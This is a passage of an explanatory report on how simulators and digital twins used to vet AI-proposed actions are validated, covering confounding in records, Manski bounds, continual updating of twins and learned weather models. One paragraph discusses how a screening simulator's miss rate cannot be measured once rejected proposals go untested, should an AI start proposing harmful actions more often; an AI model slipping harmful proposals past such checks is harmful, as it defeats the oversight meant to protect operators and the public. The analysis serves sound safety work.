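Thirteen models attempted 29 such pairs three times each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved both problems in 79 of 87 attempts and its GPT-6.1 Sol in 65, while every other model did so in fewer than half. Finding the fault was not the main difficulty, and about a quarter of the answers that correctly identified it still chose the wrong design. Even the two best models sometimes abandoned a sound recommendation because the simulator behind it had a flaw. The answer key came from another simulator rather than real hardware, and all the problems belong to one field. Even so, an AI's list of a simulator's limitations is not evidence that it has drawn the right conclusion from them.

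### What carries over to learned simulators

Most code checks assume that the program solves explicit equations. A learned simulator gets its rules from data instead, and Jakeman and colleagues find that tests based on convergence are affected most. Many neural networks have no theoretical order of convergence to compare with the measured one. There is also no standard way to refine a network, since a developer can add layers, widen them or add data. The error often stops falling because training has settled on a mediocre solution. These problems undermine both Richardson extrapolation and the use of manufactured solutions to test the order of convergence. Some other learned models, such as Gaussian processes and polynomial expansions, have the necessary theory.

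Jakeman and colleagues suggest substitutes. Developers can train the network several times, with different random starting values and different samples of the data, and report how much the predictions vary. They can also generate artificial data from a network with known parameters and check whether a network trained on that data reproduces the original's predictions. As with a manufactured solution, the tester knows the right answer in advance. The spread between trainings could replace $u_{\text{num}}$ in the reservoir calculation, but only as a lower limit, because it leaves out errors that all the networks share, such as those learned from the same faulty gauge.

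Checks that use only inputs and outputs carry over better. The table combines findings from Jakeman and colleagues and from Musah with inferences from how each check works.

| Check | Simulator built on equations | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Case worked by hand | Works | Works, but a correct answer may not extend to similar cases |
| Manufactured solution, expected order | Works | Only where convergence theory exists |
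| Grid refinement, Richardson extrapolation | Works if the solution is smooth enough | Mostly unavailable; retrain and report the spread |
| Conserved quantities | Works | Works, and matters more where the structure does not enforce them |
| Metamorphic test | Works | Works, with a tolerance for approximation error |
| Independent measurements | Works if nobody used them for calibration | Works if nobody used them for calibration or training |

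The last row is easy to get wrong. Machine learning developers routinely test a network on data held back from training, and some call this validation. Jakeman and colleagues distinguish it from validation in the engineering sense because the held-back data normally come from the same conditions as the training data.

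## Why matching the past does not show that an action's effect is right

Held-back records are also a weak test of an action's effect because the same people chose the actions in them, for the same reasons, as in the records used for fitting. Doctors give a strong drug to patients who look ill, and dam operators release water when forecasters expect a large storm. A simulator can predict very well what happens after such a choice and still be wrong about the effect of the choice.

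In the reservoir's logbook, large releases probably come before high peak lake levels, because operators make them ahead of large storms. Someone who knows only that the operator released a lot of water should therefore expect a high lake, even though releasing more water lowers the peak. That expectation is correct as a prediction from an observed condition, but anyone checking an AI's proposed release needs to know the effect of an intervention, a deliberate change to the system.

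### A drug that seems to do harm

Take an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, where doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | Treated | Recovered | Not treated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases (400) | 300 | 195 (65%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild cases (600) | 100 | 85 (85%) | 500 | 400 (80%) |
| All patients (1,000) | 400 | 280 (70%) | 600 | 450 (75%) |

Treated patients recovered less often than untreated ones, although the drug helped in both severity groups. Severity is a confounder because it influences both the choice of action and the outcome. If it is the only confounder, treating everyone would lead to 770 recoveries and treating nobody to 680. The drug would then raise the recovery rate by 9 percentage points, although in the raw comparison it appears to lower it by 5.

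A simulator that ignores severity and predicts 70% recovery with the drug and 75% without it matches the bottom row exactly. It will also match next year's records if the doctors keep prescribing the same way. But if the hospital relies on it and withdraws the drug, recovery falls from 73% to 68%, although the simulator predicted a rise to 75%.

If the records include severity, an analyst can compare patients who were equally ill. But doctors also act on things that nobody writes down, such as how a patient looks. *Digital twins*, an essay on a Stanford University website, notes that richer data, such as clinical notes and sensor readings, reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. It adds that papers on cancer twins often do not address the problem.

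A simulator can correctly predict what usually follows an action and still be wrong about the action's effect, for reasons other than confounding. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (Cao, 2026) discusses patients who stop taking the newer weight-loss drugs. In an analysis of six trials, patients regained about 60% of the lost weight within a year of stopping. In routine care, the average regain is much smaller, partly because many patients restart the drug or switch to another. A twin fitted to routine records could accurately predict the average regain after stopping but greatly underestimate it for a patient who stays off the drug.

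### Why records cannot certify a twin

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) works out what records of this kind can establish. It treats the twin as a closed box that takes a starting state $x_0$ and a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and computes a course of events, which may vary from run to run because of built-in random numbers. $X_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ denotes what would really happen at step $t$ if someone carried out those actions. Every patient has one such outcome for each possible course of treatment, but the hospital observes only the outcome of the course it gave.

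A twin is interventionally correct if, for every starting state and sequence of actions, its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the real outcomes would have under those actions. It must predict how often each course would occur, but not which course a particular patient would follow.

If some patients did not receive the actions in question, no number of records can establish this without further assumptions. In the invented hospital, the records would be the same whether none, some or all of the 600 untreated patients would have recovered with the drug. Records of a million patients would not help, because the outcome with the drug would still be missing for 60% of them. Cornish and colleagues point out that this result is standard in causal inference but seems less well known among people who work on digital twins.

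The usual solution is to assume no unmeasured confounding, meaning that people chose each action using only recorded information and chance. A randomised trial makes this true by design. It also holds if the recorded state and the action completely determine what happens next, which may be a fair assumption for some low-level engineering systems. The assumption of no unmeasured confounding rarely holds in intensive care.

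If the assumption fails, a direct comparison with records can favour the worse twin. Cornish and colleagues imagine a fleet of cars whose records omit the age of the brake pads. Drivers with worn pads avoid braking hard because the car would skid, so hard braking nearly always works in the records. A twin that represents only cars with new pads matches these records better than one that also correctly predicts skidding with worn pads.

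### Worst-case limits

Records can still refute a twin. In 1990 the economist Charles Manski published a way of calculating how far the missing outcomes could move an average. Let $R$ be the share of patients who would recover if doctors treated everyone. Doctors treated 40%, and 70% of those recovered, so treated patients who recovered make up 28% of the total. At worst, none of the other 60% would have recovered with the drug, and at best all of them would:

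$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.28 \;\le\; R \;\le\; 0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.88.$$

A twin that predicts 0.92 for these patients is wrong, regardless of how the doctors made their choices. A twin that predicts 0.60 is off by 0.17, because the true value is 0.77, but without the severity column the data can neither refute nor confirm its prediction. A twin that predicts 0.70 matches the treated patients exactly, but it is also wrong, and the data cannot refute it without that column either.

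The limits are estimated from a sample. With 1,000 patients, the upper limit has a standard error of about 0.01, and 0.92 is well above that limit. With 50 patients, the standard error is nearly 0.05, which is too large to rule out 0.92.

The interval is as wide as the share of patients who did not get the treatment, here 0.6. If an AI proposes an action that nobody has ever taken, the interval runs from 0 to 1, so the records cannot rule out any prediction of its effect.

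The method is also weak at showing whether the action is better than doing nothing, which is usually the most important question. The same calculation puts the recovery rate without the drug between 0.45 and 0.85, so the drug's effect lies somewhere between −57 and +43 percentage points. With two options and a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so worst-case limits alone can never establish that a treatment helps.

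### Treatment in several steps

Cornish and colleagues extend Manski's result to sequences of actions. Manski's original limits apply only to groups of patients defined by what was known before the first action. But a twin's user often wants to ask about patients who reached a certain state along the way, such as those with low blood pressure after a first dose who would then get a second. This is difficult because nobody knows which of the patients who missed the first dose would have had low blood pressure if they had received it.

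Their solution is to follow each patient for as long as the actual treatment agrees with the planned one, and to keep everyone who could still belong to the group at that point. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients get the first dose and 300 of them then have low blood pressure. Of these 300, 270 get the second dose and 216 of those recover. The 100 patients who missed the first dose might all belong to the group, so it could contain up to 400 people. If none of the 130 patients who missed a dose would have recovered, the recovery rate is 216/400, or 0.54. If all of them would have, it is 346/400, or about 0.87.

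The interval is 0.33 wide. If only 60 of the other 600 patients who had the first dose also got the second, then 330 of the 1,000 followed the whole plan, and Manski's limits for all patients would be 0.67 apart. The interval is narrower because doctors nearly always give the second dose when they see low blood pressure, and limits are narrow wherever most people took the action. Cornish and colleagues prove that nobody can tighten their limits without adding assumptions.

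### A physiology simulator and intensive-care records

The researchers tried the method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using records of the first four hours in intensive care for 11,677 patients with sepsis from one US hospital. The actions were hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, sorted into 25 combinations. The researchers used 5% of the patients to decide what to test and the rest for the tests, and ran 26,115 simulations with the same starting data and planned doses.

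They tested 1,442 hypotheses, each stating that Pulse's average for some quantity, in some group under some treatment, was either at least the lower limit or at most the upper one. After correcting for the number of tests, they rejected 85. Pulse's chloride levels and skin temperatures were too low, and its sodium and glucose levels were too high. With Manski's original limits, they rejected only 22 of 690 hypotheses. A less cautious statistical method raised the number of rejections from 85 to 281.

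Comparing averages alone would have misled. For blood bicarbonate, Pulse was closer to the records under one course of treatment than under another, but the test refuted Pulse for the treatment where it was closer.

The 85 rejections are solid evidence that Pulse is wrong for these patients, but it is not necessarily wrong about the effects of the treatments. The version of Pulse in the study lets users set only seven features of a patient, including heart rate and blood pressure, and starts everything else at default values. All but two of the rejections concern quantities that started at a default. Some of these errors may well come from wrong starting values rather than from a wrong response to fluids or drugs, and the test does not distinguish between these causes.

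The 1,357 hypotheses that were not rejected do not show that Pulse is right either. The stricter method rejected no hypotheses about heart rate or breathing rate, but it would not have detected any error that stayed inside the limits. Unlike a recovery rate, a blood value has no natural minimum and maximum, so the researchers cut each quantity off at roughly its 20th and 80th percentiles. A dangerously low blood pressure therefore counted the same as a moderately low one, and a simulator that missed only the emergencies could have passed. The tests also covered only four hours, and only treatments that at least one of the 583 patients set aside for planning had received. Cornish and colleagues add that their conclusions may not hold if patients or conditions change later.

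### When the reasons for the action are on record

If the records include everything that influenced the doctors' choices, much more is possible. Cao uses a correction that starts from a twin's prediction and adds its average error on treated patients, reweighted so that each kind of patient counts as much as in the whole population. In the invented hospital, take the twin that predicts 0.60 for everyone. Treated patients did better than that by 0.05 if their case was severe and by 0.25 if it was mild, so the corrected prediction is

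$$0.60 + 0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.77.$$

For the twin that predicts 0.70, the errors are −0.05 and 0.15, and the corrected value is again 0.77. In Cao's simulated weight-loss study, a correction of this kind reduced the disagreement among four twins from 0.66 to 0.03 percentage points.

This works only where some comparable patients took the action. Patients who lose a lot of weight early and have no side effects hardly ever stop the drug at six months, so for them a twin's prediction about stopping depends entirely on its equations. Cao stresses that the output looks the same whether or not the data include comparable patients who stopped. A user can tell only by checking how many there were.

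A cruder check, suited to learned simulators, is to hide the action and see whether the predictions get worse. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, collected 9,996 comparisons between treatment and control groups from 7,207 registered clinical trials. On newer trials, a model trained on this registry had 21% less squared error than a trivial guess, but 12% more error than a copy trained without any information about the drug. The full model had apparently learned which diseases and outcome measures go with large differences between groups, rather than what the drugs do.

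A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, did use the drug. Seeing it reduced the error by 20%, and when Koyun swapped the two groups, the predicted difference changed sign in 86% of cases. These figures come from a single-author preprint, and the model may have seen some of the results during training. Koyun could exclude that only for another model and 217 comparisons, where the gain was 1% with an interval from −10% to 12%. The test is cheap and easy to transfer, though. For a learned reservoir simulator, it would mean retraining without the column of releases. If the predicted peaks were just as good, their accuracy would be no evidence about what a release does. (Tests that change one input of a learned climate model and examine the response have a similar purpose.)

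### Evidence about the effect itself

A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, so severe and mild cases, along with any unrecorded differences between patients, are spread about equally across both groups. With 500 patients in each group, a trial at the invented hospital should find a difference of about 9 points, with a standard error of 2.8. That is enough to refute the simulator that predicted −5. With 100 in each group, the standard error is 6.3 and the evidence against the simulator is much weaker. A twin should be required to reproduce the difference between the groups, because it can get both recovery rates roughly right by modelling the illness alone.

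Taufiq (2024) notes in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* that trials can be expensive, slow or unethical. Trials also measure average effects, whereas a clinical twin is meant to represent one patient, who cannot both take the drug and not take it. For this reason, *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026) treats verification and validation as essential for clinical twins but not as proof that the alternative course a twin predicts is correct.

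Sometimes chance circumstances can replace the coin toss. Suppose that for several autumns, repairs kept one of the dam's gates shut on dates fixed a year ahead. The dam then released less water during storms on those dates, whatever the forecast. Comparing those storms with other autumn storms is a natural experiment on the effect of releasing water. Its weak point is the assumption that the dates were unrelated to the weather. If the engineers had scheduled the repairs for the driest weeks, the comparison would be confounded again.

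Engineers can also test the mechanism in parts by measuring the flow through a gate on a calm day and surveying how much water each metre of the lake's depth holds. From these measurements, they can calculate how a release would change the lake's level without using storm records, even if the release is larger than any so far. This is the main advantage of simulators built on known physics, and it is why an equation-based reservoir model is unlikely to learn from the logbook that releases raise the lake.

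A simulator can be wrong because it omits a process that nobody thought to include. For example, lowering a lake quickly can make its banks slip, and no measurement at the gates would reveal that. In Cao's simulation, the exact textbook equations were inconsistent with the data in every run, so Cao lets the real process depart from them by a stated amount and reports the resulting range of answers. Mechanisms are even less dependable when people are part of the system and change their behaviour in response to the action. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique.

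A small reversible trial tests the whole system at once. The operator might release 5 million cubic metres in dry weather and check whether the lake falls by half a metre and the river rises as predicted. A release of 1 million would be safer but would change the level by only 0.1 m, which is about the gauge's margin of error. Choosing the days at random keeps the operator's judgement about the weather out of the comparison. Even a perfect result covers only small actions, so if the river overflows its banks at four times the trial flow, repeating small releases will not show what happens then.

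### Must a twin be able to fail?

*A digital twin should make a risky claim* (De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues, *Nature Physics*, 2026) argues that the term "digital twin" is losing its scientific meaning as it spreads. The article proposes reserving the term for computational models that people can update, test against interventions and show to fail, which would exclude replicas that merely look like the original. An earlier paper by some of the same authors, *Challenges and opportunities for digital twins in precision medicine* (2025), argued for including simulations based on explicit biological hypotheses, which are at least easier to prove wrong.

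The results of Cornish and colleagues support the demand to test twins against what happens when someone intervenes. If records are consistent with both a correct and an incorrect prediction of an action's effect, comparing a twin only with those records does not test its predictions about actions.

As a definition, however, the standard seems too strict. Some twins only forecast, for example, when a bearing will wear out under normal use, and confounding does not prevent many such predictions. In other cases nobody should run the decisive test, such as letting a dam overflow to see whether the twin predicted it, yet those are the cases where a simulator is most useful. "Shown to fail" also needs a tolerance for error, because every model fails somewhere. Pulse's chloride errors count against using it to manage blood salts, but on Parker's view of adequacy they do not settle whether it is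 good enough to train nurses.

*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) is more permissive. It accepts simulated outcomes for both treatment and control if the user separates what validation can check from what it cannot and deals openly with the remaining gap. That is reasonable for research, but it leaves open how large a gap is acceptable when someone is about to act.

The demand of De Domenico and colleagues works better as a condition for relying on a simulated effect than as a rule about how to use a word. It does not require testing the exact action. Before the dry-weather release, the reservoir's owner could write down the predicted fall of 0.5 m, a tolerance of 0.1 m, and a commitment to stop using the twin for releases if the actual fall is outside that tolerance.

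## Engineering digital twins that keep updating

A dry-weather release tests the twin as it is on that day. By autumn the twin will have taken in thousands of new readings and some of its parameters will have changed, so the trial's result may no longer apply. Updating usually improves a twin's forecasts, but it also makes it harder to check whether the twin correctly predicts the effects of an action.

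### One turn of the loop

At the reservoir, sensors report the lake level, rainfall and gate positions every hour. State estimation combines these readings with the twin's last forecast to estimate the current state of the whole system, including things nobody measures directly, such as soil moisture in the hills. A slower step adjusts parameters, such as the share of rain that runs off. The twin then predicts the lake level for several possible releases, an operator or a control program chooses one, and the next readings show how the lake level changed. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, review such loops in engineering and stress that all of this must finish while the action can still make a difference.

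Combining a forecast with measurements is called data assimilation. In its simplest form,

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{forecast} + K \times (\text{measurement} - \text{forecast}).$$

The gain $K$ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. The Kalman filter, a standard method, calculates it from the variances of the two errors:

$$K = \frac{\sigma_{\text{forecast}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{forecast}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{measurement}}^2}.$$

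Suppose the forecast is 97.30 m with a standard error of 0.20 m, and the gauge reads 97.50 m with a standard error of 0.10 m. Then $K$ is 0.8 and the new estimate is 97.46 m. Its standard error is 0.09 m, smaller than that of either the forecast or the gauge. Sel and colleagues report that medical twins use the same filter, for example to handle the uncertainty in blood-vessel diameters measured from scans.

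### When the level is right and the release is wrong

Suppose each of the dam's gates passes 0.8 million cubic metres an hour, but the twin's table gives 1 million. With one gate open and no inflow, the lake falls by 8 cm an hour, while the twin computes a fall of 10 cm. Every forecast is therefore too low, and each gauge reading corrects the estimate upward. With a gain of 0.8, the forecast error settles at 2.5 cm and each correction reduces it to 0.5 cm, so the level on the operator's screen looks right apart from gauge noise.

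No future readings can correct the twin's forecast of a planned release, so the hourly errors of 2 cm add up. If the gate stays open for 20 hours, the twin predicts a fall of 2.0 m, but the lake falls by only 1.6 m. If a storm brought 48 million cubic metres of water, the twin would predict a peak of 99.8 m, but the lake would reach 100.2 m, above the crest of the dam. An operator watching the gauge could keep the gate open longer, but only if the rain had not yet arrived.

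Updating the parameters may not fix this. The lake could be falling slowly because the gate passes too little water, or because an extra 0.2 million cubic metres an hour is coming in from the hills. Either would make the lake fall by 8 cm an hour. If the update wrongly raises the inflow, the forecasts for one open gate become exactly right. But if the operator then opens a second gate, the twin predicts a fall of 18 cm an hour, while the lake actually falls by 16 cm. In their review, Chen and colleagues warn that operating data alone may not separate such explanations. Here, shutting the gates for ten hours would settle the question, because the lake would rise by 20 cm if the extra inflow were real and otherwise stay level.

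Production lines can have the same problem. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Mertens and Denil, 2025) describes a twin of a car-parts production line with two areas joined by conveyors. The twin's developers, Overbeck and colleagues, repeatedly compare the number of parts made in the plant with the number made in the twin, using the relative variation and a normalised root mean square error. They give the model new parameters when these measures exceed their thresholds.

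Comparing the twin's count of finished parts with the plant's is a sensible check on output, but the count mostly reflects the slower area. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first area can make 100 parts an hour and the second 110, but the twin has the second at 140. Plant and twin both produce 100 parts an hour, so their counts match. If an AI then proposes speeding up the first area to 130, the twin predicts 130 parts an hour, but the plant delivers 110. Comparing each area's speed in the plant and the twin while that area has a full supply of parts would reveal the error before anyone paid for faster machines.

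### Each update makes a partly new model

Correcting the lake level in the twin doesn't change the twin's rules, so earlier tests of those rules still count. Changing a parameter alters how the twin responds to every storm or release that the parameter affects. Retraining a neural network can alter its response to anything.

Suppose the twin passed its tests in spring, when the share of rain that runs off was set at 60%. After a dry summer with a few light showers, the updates have lowered it to 40%, which fits the summer well because dry soil absorbs most of a shower. In October a storm drops 80 million cubic metres of rain on soaked hills. The spring version would predict an inflow of 48 million cubic metres, but the updated version predicts 32 million, so its predicted peak is 1.6 m lower. Repeating the dry-weather release trial would not reveal the change, because its result does not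 depend on rain.

The corresponding problem in neural networks is called catastrophic forgetting. A network retrained on a few weeks of calm operation may get worse at predicting conditions it once predicted well, such as floods.

Leaving the twin unchanged doesn't solve the problem, because the real system changes too. Mertens and Denil list maintenance, wear and user error as causes. Silt can also fill part of the lake, so that the same volume of water raises the level more than it used to. People may also start to use the twin for a different purpose. Hua, Lazarova-Molnar and Francis note in *Validation of Digital Twins* (2022) that changing the operating objective may require realigning the model, which at the time meant stopping operations and reconfiguring it by hand.

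### Advice that changes the evidence

If the operator releases water because the twin predicts an overflow, and the lake then stays below the crest, nobody learns whether the warning was right. Maintenance engineers face the same problem. The review *Predictive maintenance using digital twins* (2022) names the lack of failure data as a key challenge, because people often repair machines before they fail.

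The same gap affects a simulator that screens an AI's proposals. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, the simulator passed 911, of which 20 were harmful, and rejected 89. If the operator carries out only the proposals that pass, the records can show the 20 harmful ones, assuming the harm is visible, but they contain no outcomes for the 89 rejected ones. The false-pass rate could therefore be anywhere from 18% (20 of 109), if all 89 would have been harmful, to 100%, if none would have been. The owner can measure how often a passed proposal does harm, but not what share of harmful proposals the simulator catches, which matters as soon as the AI starts proposing harmful actions more often.

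Retraining on such records can make the twin worse. The records contain many large storms after which the lake stayed safe because operators acted on the twin's warnings and released water. If those releases are missing from the data or poorly measured, a network trained on the records may predict that large storms hardly raise the lake, and would then stop giving the warnings.

Good advice also narrows the range of the data, because an effective control program keeps the system close to its preferred condition. Before deployment, engineers can choose experiments that cover the whole range of planned use. Mertens and Denil point out that data collected during operation covers only the conditions that normal work produces, usually without deliberate repeats.

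Some of the missing evidence can be recovered. A maintenance team can open a sample of the bearings it replaces and measure the wear. When two releases are both clearly safe, the operator can choose between them at random, which avoids the confounding in ordinary records. But no one should carry out rejected proposals just to find out whether they would have done harm, so the owner needs small trials or a separately built simulator to evaluate them.

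### Checks on a twin in use

The simplest remedy is to score each forecast before the measurement corrects it. The corrected estimate already contains the gauge reading, so comparing the two is nearly circular. The forecast should also extend as far ahead as the decision requires. In the gate example, the error is 2.5 cm one hour ahead but 40 cm over an uncorrected 20-hour release. Engineers can also rerun the twin afterwards with the actions people took and compare the result with what happened. This method is common, according to Chen and colleagues' review, but it tests only the actions that people chose.

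A twin that discards its corrections after use loses evidence of errors in its model. In the gate example, the hourly corrections average 2 cm, which is too small to notice against gauge noise of 10 cm. Over 20 hours, however, they add 40 cm of water that the model cannot account for, and gauge noise would explain only about 10 cm of that.

Engineers detect changes over longer periods by tracking the residuals, which are the differences between measurements and forecasts. One method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), keeps a running total of the residuals. Suppose the daily residuals normally scatter around zero by about 5 cm. Each day, the engineer adds the new residual to the total, subtracts an allowance of 2 cm, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. If the residuals begin to average 6 cm, the total grows by about 4 cm a day and passes an alarm level of 20 cm after about five days,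 even though a single residual of 6 cm would not look unusual.

Such an alarm sounds only after the forecasts have become worse, and it cannot detect a fault that was present from the start and that the engineer took to be normal. The alarm level is hard to choose because, as Chen and colleagues note, a model's average error may be only weakly related to how well the controlled system performs. Monitoring more quantities produces more false alarms. If 50 independent quantities each have a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, at least one will sound on about two days in five. Lucio, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, therefore favour methods that monitor several variables together, though they find that diagnosing the cause of a deviation remains difficult.

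Updates need their own check. Chen and colleagues describe keeping two copies of the model. The live copy supports decisions while engineers or an automatic procedure update the idle copy, which replaces the live one only after passing a test on new data. New data usually come from quiet conditions, so the owner should add a fixed set of tests, such as past floods, the dry-weather release and the conserved quantities. It also helps to run the old and new versions on a stored set of proposed actions and have a person review every case where the verdict changes. In the runoff example, that comparison would reveal the 1.6 m drop before the October storm.

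Fixed tests can become outdated too. If contractors have replaced a gate, a correct update may fail a test based on a flood from before the gate was replaced.

The owner of a digital twin has to store each version of the model with its parameters, input data and test results, and record which version supported which decision. Without these records, no one can tell whether last year's successful trial tested the version now in use, or restore the last version that passed.

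The last remedy is to stop using the twin when its inputs leave the validity domain, and to fall back on something simpler, such as the dam's written release rules. Checking each input against its tested range is easy, but it can miss untested combinations, such as heavy rain and a full lake on the same day when the records contain each only separately. It also can't check an important quantity that has no sensor. People are most likely to need the fallback in an emergency, so they have to practise it and know that it is safe. Hua and colleagues found that the literature had hardly addressed how to report that a twin's model has become invalid, even though the operator and everyone else who relies on it need to know.

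### Testing updates on a simulated metal printer

*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these remedies in one system. Its main example is directed energy deposition, a form of 3D printing in which a machine melts metal while adding it to a part. A neural network predicts how the process will respond to possible control settings over the next several steps. A control program uses these predictions to choose settings that keep the process close to a target and within set limits, and it repeats the calculation as new measurements arrive.

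The system first has to detect when it needs updating. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error until the average gradient, which measures how the error changes with each parameter, is about zero. If the material later starts to behave differently, the average gradient moves away from zero. Monitoring the gradient can therefore reveal that the relation between input and output has changed and indicate which part of the network no longer fits.

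After an alarm, the system updates the network on a batch of recent data using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. This reduces the risk that the network overfits a few noisy measurements or loses abilities it already had.

Before the new version replaces the old one, a statistical test compares their prediction errors on the same measurements. Neighbouring errors tend to be alike, so the test (a paired moving-block bootstrap) resamples them in blocks of consecutive measurements. If 200 errors came in runs of ten nearly identical values, they would carry about as much information as 20 independent errors. Treating them as 200 independent errors would make the standard error about three times too small, and a chance improvement could easily look real.

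The researchers tried the system on a small mathematical process that changed abruptly and on the printer, whose material properties changed gradually. The predictions and their uncertainty ranges improved in the periods they evaluated after updates. On the printer, the control program also followed its target more closely and broke its limits less often than with the other methods they tested.

The printer in this study was simulated, however. This let the researchers introduce a known change and see how the twin responded, which is hard to do on a real machine, but the results do not cover unexpected sensor faults or physical processes missing from the simulation. A better forecast on recent measurements shows an improvement near the settings the control program has been using, and the researchers warn that adaptive control can favour a model that is accurate only in the current operating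 region. If an AI proposed a very different setting, passing the update test would be weak evidence that the prediction was right.

*On the Development of the Structural Digital Twin* describes a twin built for an unmanned aircraft and tested with flight data. The twin calculates fatigue crack growth from flight parameters, and its developers correct it when they get inspection results. Inspections are much less frequent than lake gauge readings, so the twin has to predict further ahead between corrections. This makes each inspection a harder test of the model, but an error can also grow for longer before anyone notices it.

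### What published twins report

Surveys suggest that few published twins are checked this way. Lucio and colleagues cite a review by Santos and colleagues of more than 70 applications of simulation-based twins. Only one application included periodic evaluation after the twin went into use. In *Verification and validation of digital twins* (2025), Bitencourt, Wooley and Harris reviewed work on manufacturing twins and concluded that "very little research" reported both verifying and validating the twin. Mertens and Denil quote an earlier survey by Dalibor and colleagues, who called the number of publications that check twins against their real counterparts during operation "vanishingly low".

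*A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) examined 149 studies that claimed to have created or evaluated a digital twin of a person. Only 18 of them (12%) met the National Academies' definition, and one of those 18 updated the physical side automatically, through a defibrillator. The largest group, 56 studies, built personalised models that received no continuing updates and supported no decisions. Two of the 149 studies explicitly mentioned verification, validation and uncertainty quantification.

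These figures measure what researchers publish, which may differ from what operators do. A company can test its twin every week without publishing a paper, and 87% of the studies in the medical survey came from universities and medical institutions. Tudor and colleagues also counted explicit mentions, so they might have missed a study that compared its model with patient data without using those terms. The surveys therefore show that someone who wants to rely on a published twin will seldom find the evidence needed to judge it, but they don't show that most twins are inaccurate.

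The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), first released in 2023, calls for continual verification, validation and uncertainty quantification that respond to changes in the physical system, the model, the data and the decision. The National Academies recommend that US federal agencies make this work integral to new digital twin programmes, and ask for research on how much of it can be automated during operation. They also want users to be told about every update and how it changed the validation results.

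They did not set an interval for repeating the tests, and Sel and colleagues still treat the right frequency as an open question. A fixed interval would probably be wrong for most twins, since a lake can go months without a storm while a printer's material changes within a day. It makes more sense to repeat the tests after any update that could change a decision, and before any decision that depends on a part of the model nobody has tested since it last changed. Few developers seem to repeat them even after updates. In their 2026 review, Chen and colleagues found that most existing methods either stop the machine to test an updated model or use the update immediately on the assumption that it is better.

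## Learned weather models and events outside their training data

A digital twin is hard to check in use because each update changes it and acting on its advice changes what happens next. Weather forecasting largely avoids both problems. A forecasting centre can run the same neural network for months, changing only the starting conditions, and its forecasts don't affect the weather. Forecasters can also compare every prediction, anywhere in the world, with what happened a few days later. This makes weather the best case for validating a learned simulator. But the dam example depends on a storm larger than any in the dam's records, and scores for everyday forecasts provide little evidence about such storms.

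### How a neural weather model works

Developers train these networks on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. The most common one, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It combines observations with a physics-based model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere at regular times since the mid-20th century. Pangu-Weather, an early neural model, was trained on data from 1979 to 2017. It represents the atmosphere at one moment with about 72 million numbers, 69 for each of about a million grid points. These include wind, temperature and humidity at 13 levels.

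The network receives one such state and predicts the state a fixed time later. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the average error. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next starting state. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so a 32-hour forecast takes one step of 24 hours, one of 6 and two of 1. An error in an early step carries over into all later ones.

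A physics-based weather model solves equations of motion that still apply on a record-breaking day. A neural model relies only on patterns learned from a few decades of weather, but it can run up to 10,000 times faster. ECMWF put its neural model, AIFS, into operation in 2025 and added an ensemble version the same year. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration followed with its own neural models in December 2025. Both organizations still run physics-based models.

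The best neural models now match or beat physics-based ones on everyday weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, using forecasts started at 708 times in 2022. HRES had slightly smaller errors for temperature and wind one day ahead, but Aurora was the most accurate for temperature at longer range, followed by GraphCast.

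A weakness of the daily scores is that they usually compare forecasts with a reanalysis or a similar product rather than with thermometer readings. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four neural models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For forecasts two days ahead, all four had better temperature scores than the ensemble when ERA5 was the reference. When the reference was ECMWF's operational analysis, three of the four had errors 43% to 61% higher than the ensemble's. The fourth, which its developers had fine-tuned on that analysis, had errors 31% lower. A dam operator should therefore look for scores against local rain gauges.

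### Why a good average can hide a missed storm

Suppose two models forecast the reservoir's inflow on 1,000 occasions, one of which is a great storm. Model A is wrong by 2 million cubic metres on ordinary occasions and by 30 million in the storm. Model B is wrong by 3 million and 5 million. Their mean squared errors are

$$\frac{999 \times 2^2 + 30^2}{1000} \approx 4.9 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{999 \times 3^2 + 5^2}{1000} \approx 9.0.$$

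Model A has by far the better score, but only model B would have warned the operator.

Training on squared error creates a further problem, because the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all possible outcomes. Say that a week ahead there is a 30% chance that a storm will hit the hills and bring 45 million cubic metres, and a 70% chance that it will miss and bring 5 million. The best forecast by this measure is

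$$0.3 \times 45 + 0.7 \times 5 = 17 \text{ million}.$$

The inflow will be either 5 or 45 million. Without a release, 45 million would raise the lake from 97 m to 101.5 m, over the top of the dam. An inflow of 17 million would raise it only to 98.7 m, which looks safe.

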